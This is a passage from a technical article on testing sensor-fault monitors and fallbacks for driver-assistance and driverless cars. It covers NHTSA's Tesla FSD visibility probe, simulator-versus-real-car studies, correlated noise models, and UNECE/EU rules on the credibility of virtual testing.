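Tesla says publicly that drivers must pay attention and intervene if necessary, Malay Mail reports. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also disputes that glare blinds the cameras. In Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk says Tesla uses "direct photon count", which takes data straight from the camera's sensor and bypasses the processor that normally turns it into a picture. He says this lets the car drive almost straight at the sun, and that in fog it probably sees slightly better than the average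 person.

Part of this is plausible, since image processing can discard detail that the sensor recorded. But bypassing the processor can't restore detail where the sensor has saturated or where fog has scattered the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide its test results and assess whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

Musk's case against radar is partly about cross-checks. Electrek, which covers the dispute in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), published messages in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Without radar or lidar, Tesla's monitor can't check the cameras against a different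 kind of sensor that fog and glare affect less.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contains 24 requests. In one, NHTSA asks for all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. Another concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks for counts of correct, false and missed detections, and for details of any changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Such changes could also make the detector miss more real hazards.

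Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 20 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall. The recall in the title covered about 2.03 million vehicles and came more than two years before this engineering analysis.

### What to time

The July letter is also a useful list of what to measure in any monitor. NHTSA asks for four intervals, all of which a tester can read from a simulation log:

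| Interval | Start and end in the log |
|---|---|
| Obscured view to recognition | Fault onset to the monitor's first alarm |
| Recognition to decision | First alarm to the choice between continuing and disengaging |
| Recognition to alert | First alarm to the first light or sound |
| Alert to disengagement | First light or sound to the release of the controls |

NHTSA also asks about any braking or steering before the system disengages and, for each crash, the time since the last alert and the speed at impact. A tester should also record how long the driver takes to respond and how long it takes until the car is safe, because a prompt alert doesn't help if the handover finishes too late.

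The first interval is the hardest to measure on the road, because someone has to judge from video when the fog came into view. In a simulator, the tester sets when the fog starts, so the time is known exactly.

### Choosing a fallback

A driver-assistance system can hand over to the person at the wheel, but a driverless car has to reach safety by itself. On a 2025 earnings call, a Tesla executive said that a customer's car tells the driver to take over if its computer fails, and that Tesla wanted to avoid this in its planned driverless service.

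| Fallback | Driver assistance | Driverless vehicle | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Gives the driver more time | Usually a good first step | Faster traffic behind |
| Use the remaining sensors | Keeps the car stable during the handover | May allow it to reach a safe place | The remaining sensors share the fault |
| Stop in lane | Last resort if the driver doesn't respond | Last resort if it can't see well enough to change lane | A collision from behind |
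| Pull over | Useful if the car can see to the side | Usually safer than stopping in lane | Changing lane with poor sensors |
| Hand over | The main fallback | Impossible without a driver on board | A slow, distracted or dazzled driver |

To choose a reduced speed, the car needs to know how far its sensors can still see. With a visible distance d, braking a and a delay of τ seconds, the highest speed at which it can stop within that distance is:

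- v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

With 7 m/s² of braking and a half-second delay, this gives 23 m/s at a 50 m range, but only 13 m/s at 18 m. A monitor that reports only "healthy" or "degraded" therefore isn't enough. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the more useful figure, the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

Stopping in lane can be dangerous in fog. If a driver approaching from behind at 20 m/s first sees the stopped car at 50 m, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the driver hits it at 11 m/s. Pulling over avoids this danger but requires a reliable view of the neighbouring lane or shoulder.

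A car that has completely lost its forward view can leave its lane even when braking in a straight line. From 30 m/s, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 m. With 0.9 m to spare on each side, the car stays in its lane only if its heading is within about 0.3 degrees of the lane's direction. Hard braking takes 64 m and allows an error of 0.8 degrees, but leaves following traffic less time to react. On a bend, the car also needs a stored record of the shape of the road ahead.

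### Testing monitor and fallback together

A monitor with a high detection rate can still be useless if the fallback starts too late, so the two need to run together in a closed-loop test. Both must receive the corrupted readings, not the simulator's true values. Six kinds of run separate the possible causes of a crash:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fault, monitor off | The danger without protection |
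| Fault, monitor and fallback on | The danger with protection |
| Fault, fallback triggered exactly at onset | The best result possible with this fallback |
| No fault, monitor on | The false-alarm rate |
| No fault, fallback triggered at random | The danger of a false alarm |
| Fault, then another fault during the fallback | The safety of the fallback itself |

Suppose the car crashes in 30% of runs without the monitor, 12% with it, and 8% when the simulator triggers the fallback as soon as the sensor starts to degrade. A faster or more sensitive monitor could then lower the crash rate by at most 4 percentage points. Eliminating the remaining 8% would require a better fallback or a controller that tolerates degraded sensors better.

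The random triggers matter because false alarms can be more common than faults. A monitor that raises one false alarm every 10,000 seconds raises 360,000 in a million hours. If each alarm makes the car stop in its lane, and one stop in 10,000 causes a crash, false alarms cause 36 crashes per million hours. In the earlier invented example, undetected faults caused only 0.85. The monitor would do far less harm if a single alarm only slowed the car slightly.

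When a second sensor fails during a fallback, a shared cause is a greater concern than coincidence. If an unrelated fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, the chance of it starting during a 20-second fallback is about 1 in 2 million. But fog that blinds the camera may soon disable the lidar too, and steering towards the shoulder may point a side camera at the sun. A good test case starts with glare on the front camera, lets the car begin to pull over using its lidar, and freezes the lidar just as the car crosses the lane line. The tester can repeat the test, freezing the lidar at the first alert in one run and in the last few metres before the car stops in another.

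A sensor that recovers during a fallback manoeuvre can also cause trouble. If fog thins for half a second, the car might cancel its lane change, then start it again when the fog returns. Testing recoveries of 0.5, 2 and 10 seconds shows whether the car completes one manoeuvre or keeps switching between two.

Tests should also vary the simulated driver's response time, using 1, 3, 6 and 10 seconds, and include some runs in which nobody responds. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026, the driver told investigators that they had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, but a handover test that assumes an alert driver would leave out such a case.

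## How simulated sensor noise differs from real failure, and how to check a simulator

Software-generated errors caused most of the crashes and alarms in these tests. A controller that copes with such errors may still fail when its lens is actually dirty, and one that fails in the simulator may drive well on the road. Which is more likely depends on how the simulated error differs from the real one.

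### Four differences

| Simulated noise is usually | Real faults often | Test too mild if | Test too harsh if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from one reading to the next | Persist for seconds or for the whole drive | The car averages out the noise | The controller reacts strongly to sudden changes |
| Centred on the truth | Push the reading in one direction | Errors cancel over time | The tester turns up the noise to compensate |
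| The same size everywhere | Grow with distance, darkness or bad weather | Conditions are bad | Conditions are good |
| Separate for each sensor | Affect several sensors at once | The backup sensor shares the fault | Every sensor is noisy all the time |

Independent noise usually makes a test too mild, because the car's inertia averages it out. But it can make the test too harsh for a controller that responds strongly to changes in a reading, such as the TORCS accelerator program described earlier.

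Increasing the noise is a poor substitute for adding a bias. In the worked steering example, independent noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.5 m to move the car as much as the 0.5 m bias did. Errors of that size would often put the car's measured position outside its lane, which would rarely happen with a working lane sensor. The controller might fail for that reason alone.

Simulated noise of constant size can be too large in some conditions and too small in others. Suppose a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in clear weather and 1 m in fog, and fog is present 5% of the time. The overall standard deviation is 0.24 m. If a simulator uses this figure throughout, its noise is more than twice the real level in clear weather and about a quarter of the real level in fog. About 1.8% of real readings would be off by more than 0.9 m, compared with only 0.02% of simulated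 readings.

Modeling each sensor's failures separately misses failures that share a cause. If a camera and a lidar are each unusable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time. If fog causes half of each sensor's outages by disabling both at once, both are out at least 0.5% of the time, which is at least 50 times as often.

### PilotNet's misleading simulator scores

At first, networks that scored better in PilotNet's video replay also drove better on the road. That changed in mid-2019, when the network learned to steer by distortions in the warped images. Bojarski and colleagues got a clue when they saw networks trained only to stay in their lane change lanes perfectly on lane-change recordings that had been included in the tests by accident.

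The warping treats the world as flat, so objects that stand above the road, such as lamp posts, look distorted. The distortion grows as the simulated car moves away from the path of the car that recorded the video. The training images contained the same distortions, paired with steering that led back to the human driver's path. A network could therefore learn to steer towards the least distorted view. This earned a high score in the replay, but a real camera's images contain no such distortions. Networks even learned to do this from flat synthetic scenes, where the warping left traces too faint for a person to see.

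To measure the problem, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the road should drive the same line in both replays. One that follows the distortions will shift towards the human's line. The score is:

- affinity = ½ × | (y_L − y_avg)/h_L + (y_R − y_avg)/h_R | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two replays, y_avg is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human's distances. If the human drove 1 m to either side and the network 0.5 m, the score is 50%. Subtracting the mean removes any constant bias, so a network that always drives 30 cm too far left still scores zero.

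Networks trained to copy the human driver's path often scored above 50%. The team then trained them to aim for the lane centre, which people had marked in the images. Human drivers wander around the centre, so the least distorted view no longer matched the correct path. Scores fell below 5%, and the car drove very well on the road.

Simulated sensor faults could create the same problem. If software draws every patch of mud with the same soft edge, a network or a blockage detector may learn to recognise that edge. Testing it on images from a camera with real mud on the lens would show whether this had happened.

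### The same faults on a small car and its virtual copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulator with a real car. They used a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11 m track and built a virtual copy of both, matching the camera's position, field of view and frame rate. They trained three steering network designs twice, once on simulated images for the virtual car and once on real images for the physical one. Each network then drove one lap with each of 19 image corruptions at five severity levels. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

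| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Stayed on track, simulator | Stayed on track, real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast or colour | 45 | 40% | 16% |
| Blur | 75 | 28% | 17% |
| Noise | 60 | 25% | 28% |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 60 | 7% | 12% |
| Compression, pixelation or warping | 45 | 67% | 78% |
| All | 285 | 31% | 28% |

The totals are close because differences in opposite directions nearly cancel. The simulator underestimated the effect of brightness and blur and slightly overestimated the effect of the other corruptions, although only the difference in the first row is clearly too large to be due to chance. The real car also failed more seriously, leaving the track without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 in the simulator. When the tests are compared one by one, the outcome was equally severe in 58%, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in the simulator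 in 15%.

A pass in the simulator was weak evidence that the real car would pass, since the real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the virtual car passed. Stocco and colleagues found that each network's uncertainty in the simulator, measured with the same method Aich and colleagues used, could help choose which passes to repeat on the real car. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty would have halved the work and found 21 of the 25 failures.

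Deliberate attacks gave the opposite result. Stocco and colleagues calculated a faint pattern that pushed the steering to one side when added to every image. It caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated tests but only 22 of 36 real ones, and no attack did more damage on the real car than in simulation. They suggest that the natural variation in real images disrupts such a precise pattern. A simulator with very clean images may therefore exaggerate the danger of worst-case errors.

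Even without corruptions, the real car followed a less smooth path than the simulated one and corrected its steering more often, probably because of noisier images and the delay before its wheels respond. The distributions of the two cars' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, so a tester who compared only those would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

The study has two limits. The virtual and real cars used separately trained networks, so some of the differences between them may come from training. Software added the corruptions in both settings, so the study compares simulated faults on simulated and real images, with no real mud or rain.

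There is less evidence from full-size cars. The Volkswagen study described earlier compared recorded data with live driving and did not use a simulator. Tian and colleagues used a genetic search to find violations in simulation, and more than 60% of them also occurred on a real vehicle. That figure does not measure how many real failures the simulator missed.

### A racing controller moved from simulator to track

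A simulator can also mislead when the sensors are nearly perfect. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues fitted a simulated car to 36 minutes of recorded driving, trained a controller entirely in simulation, and then raced it on a real radio-controlled car without further training. Its fastest lap of a 17 m track took 5.56 seconds, compared with 5.85 for an expert human driver.

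Two details of the design had a large effect:

- **Response time.** A controller trained without the delays in the steering and motor averaged 6.79 seconds a lap on the real track, against 5.77 for the one trained with them.
- **Type of command.** The successful controller set how quickly the wheel speed should change. Another version set the wheel speed directly and did about as well in simulation, but on the real track it often ran more than 20 cm over the edge and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

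Cameras around the room tracked the car's position, so its own sensors could not have caused either result. If the controllers had run on the track with an ordinary on-board position estimate, a tester could easily have mistaken a fault in the vehicle model for sensor noise.

Czechmanowski and colleagues also varied the simulated tyre friction slightly from run to run so that the controller would not depend on one exact value. With larger variations, the car strayed less beyond the track limits but drove more slowly. Sensor noise involves the same trade-off, because a controller trained for every possible error may drive too cautiously for the errors that actually occur.

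### Ways to make simulated errors more realistic

| Method | Main strength | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error model fitted to logs | Matches the size and persistence of common errors | Faults that are rare or absent in the logs |
| Measured errors added in training | Matches one particular vehicle | Errors outside the measured drives |
| Physics-based sensor model | Can simulate conditions nobody has recorded | Unknown dirt and wear, and effects too slow to compute |
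| Replay of recorded faults | Keeps the exact timing and joint failures | Changes in the error when the car takes another path |
| Simulator rebuilt from real footage | Keeps real textures and lighting | Places and conditions that are not in the footage |

**Fitted error models** imitate the output of the perception software instead of the sensor signal. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues built one in *PEM* (2023) from 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes in which people had marked the true positions of objects. They ran the recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared the detected objects with the marked ones.

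The model divides the area around the car into cells 10 m deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility in each. For each cell and visibility level, it gives the probability that a detected object stays detected, the probability that a missed object reappears, and the average size and spread of the position error. For cells with little data, it draws on neighbouring cells. The model therefore includes bias, the effect of distance and the persistence of missed detections, which simple noise leaves out.

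The team then used the fitted models in simulated drives, including one in which a pedestrian stepped into the road. With the model fitted to camera data, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, mainly because of position errors. With the lidar model, it never came that close. The two sensors detected the pedestrian about equally often, so comparing detection rates alone would have missed this difference.

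This model leaves out several kinds of fault. It starts from real objects, so it cannot produce false ones. It treats each object separately, so it cannot represent glare that hides three cars at once. At every step it draws a new position error around the average for that cell, so the error is less persistent than that of a slowly drifting estimate. It also has no separate setting for weather.

Its detection gaps may also be too short. If a missed object has a 50% chance of staying missed at each half-second step, the average gap is one second, and only one in 512 lasts five seconds or more. A patch of mud could easily hide a car for that long.

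Piazzoni and colleagues rightly say that such a model should be judged by whether the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this fully takes physical tests. They describe comparing the size and distribution of the errors as easier but less effective.

**Adding measured errors in training** helped the racing drone Swift beat champion human pilots. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues describe how they recorded the drone's true position during real flights, subtracted it from the drone's own estimate and fitted a model to the differences. They then added errors from this model while training the controller further in simulation. The method suits a known vehicle on a known course. It needs new measurements if the lighting changes or a faster controller blurs the camera image more.

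**Physics-based sensor models** calculate the signal itself, such as the lidar echo in fog. They can simulate conditions that have not been recorded, but the result depends on quantities that a tester seldom knows, such as the thickness of a film of dirt. Piazzoni and colleagues consider these models too computationally demanding and not yet realistic enough. Perception programs trained on synthetic data tend to do worse on real data, and those trained on real data tend to do worse on synthetic data.

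**Replaying a recorded fault** adds the error from a real drive to the simulator's clean readings. This preserves jumps, drifts and simultaneous failures without modeling them. However, the error can stop matching the scene when the simulated car takes a different path. For example, if it turns away from a low sun earlier than the recorded car did, the glare should end earlier too, but the replayed glare continues until the recorded time.

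**Simulators rebuilt from footage** have a similar limit. PilotNet's replay could not change the time of day or let the simulated car take an exit that the recording car had passed. When the simulated car strayed too far, the software counted a failure and returned the car to the middle of the road. A severe sensor fault makes the car stray this far, so the replay shows that the car lost control but little of what happens next.

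### A noise model with memory

The simplest improvement on independent noise is to carry part of each error over to the next step. This version has a memory of 1 second, meaning that the correlation falls by a factor of 2.7 every second, and runs at TORCS's step of 20 milliseconds:

```
memory = 1.0                          # seconds
step   = 0.02                         # seconds
carry  = exp(-step / memory)          # 0.980
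fresh  = sigma * sqrt(1 - carry^2)    # 0.198 * sigma

error = sigma * normal()
bias  = bias_sigma * normal()         # once per drive

at each step:
    reading = truth + bias + error
    error   = carry * error + fresh * normal()
```

Each call to `normal()` draws a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At each step, the error keeps 98% of its previous value and, with sigma at 0.5 m, gains a random change with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m. The square root keeps the standard deviation of the error at 0.5 m. If the tester adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.5 m at every step, the standard deviation of the error grows to about 2.5 m.

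The carry-over factor depends on the time step. At CARLA's usual 50-millisecond step, a 1-second memory needs a factor of 0.951. Copying the 0.98 from TORCS would lengthen the memory to about 2.5 seconds.

If two sensors' errors share a cause, the tester can use the same random numbers for part of each error. Freezes, dropouts and sudden jumps need separate fault models because this kind of noise only drifts.

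### Checking the model against logs

The tester first needs the true values, for example from motion capture, a survey-grade positioning system or human labels. The clocks that timestamp the true values and the sensor readings must agree before the tester subtracts one set from the other, because a timing error would look like a position error.

| Property | What to calculate from the logs | Sign of a poor model |
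|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average error for each drive | Real averages differ from drive to drive, simulated ones don't |
| Spread | Standard deviation and share of very large errors | Real errors exceed three standard deviations more often |
| Persistence | Correlation after 0.02, 0.1, 1, 10 and 60 seconds, and the lengths of gaps | Real errors last longer |
| Conditions | The first three, separately for distance, light, weather and speed | One setting fits clear days but not fog |
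| Joint failures | How often two sensors are bad at the same time | Real failures coincide more often |

It is best to fit the model to some drives and check it on others, because splitting a single drive at random would put almost identical readings in both halves.

Estimating a sensor's bias takes a long log when errors persist from one reading to the next. Ten minutes at 20-millisecond steps gives 30,000 readings, but if the errors have a correlation time of 1 second, those readings determine the average error only as well as 300 independent ones would. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the estimated bias has a standard error of 3 cm, ten times what the formula for independent readings gives.

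Checking persistence at only one interval can also mislead. Suppose half of the sensor's variance is independent noise and half is drift with a 1-second memory. The correlation between neighbouring readings is then 0.49. A tester who used 0.49 as the carry-over factor would build a noise model with a memory of only 28 milliseconds. In the worked steering example, that model predicts that the car will wander by 0.09 m, while the real errors would make it wander by 0.29 m. Comparing readings 1 second apart reveals the mistake, because their correlation is 0.18 in the log and almost zero in the model.

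The final check is to drive. The tester runs the same controller in the simulator and on a real vehicle, changing one thing at a time:

| Drive, in both settings | Likely cause of a new difference |
|---|---|
| No fault, true position supplied from outside | The vehicle model |
| No fault, the car's own sensors | The model of normal sensor noise |
| Fault that software adds to the readings | The response to the same fault on real data |
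| Physical fault, such as dirt on the lens | The fault model |

The comparison should measure the car's position and safety margins, since the steering commands in *Mind the Gap!* matched even though the paths didn't. A closed course, low speed and a driver ready to take over make the last two drives feasible. Each drive needs to be repeated, because one safe drive in each setting is little evidence that the settings agree.

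### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The same duty extends to track and road tests (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

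The rules are not yet in force everywhere. UN Regulation No. 185 is the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. A parallel version covers countries such as the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each of those governments decides how much of it to put into national law.

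A manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on this case, safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will therefore have to justify their simulators for each use. A June proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require them to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

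The credibility and testing provisions for a second phase are still under discussion, and a working group began reviewing them in October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan also asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. An error model that alters a list of objects doesn't help with these systems, so the manufacturer would have to justify the simulated images instead.

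Europe already has similar requirements. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, on EUR-Lex, include criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains, and the UN rules for driver-assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, have an annex on the subject. The EU rules assess credibility through five properties, which can also be applied to a TORCS sensor test:

| Property | Question | TORCS sensor test |
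|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator represent? | Errors in distance, position and speed, but no weather or pedestrians |
| Accuracy | How well does it match real data? | Unknown until someone compares it with a particular car and its sensors |
| Correctness | Are the data and the code sound? | Testable, because the code is open and simple faults have known answers |
| Usability | Can trained people run it reliably? | Yes, if they record versions, settings and random seeds |
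| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the intended use? | Good for comparing faults on a race track, poor for approving a road car |

A carefully logged TORCS test can support the claim that a controller fails in TORCS when its range finders freeze for half a second at the entry to a bend. It can also justify testing that fault early on a real car, or rejecting a controller that cannot handle even a mild version of it. Ranking two controllers for a real car requires more evidence, because the two racing controllers that did equally well in simulation performed very differently on the track.

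TORCS results alone cannot establish a crash rate for public roads or show that a car is safe in rain. In *Mind the Gap!*, the simulator used a virtual copy of the exact car and track, yet the real car failed 29% of the tests that the simulated car had passed. An ordinary TORCS car and track do not match the real ones, so a pass in TORCS is even weaker evidence that the real car would pass.
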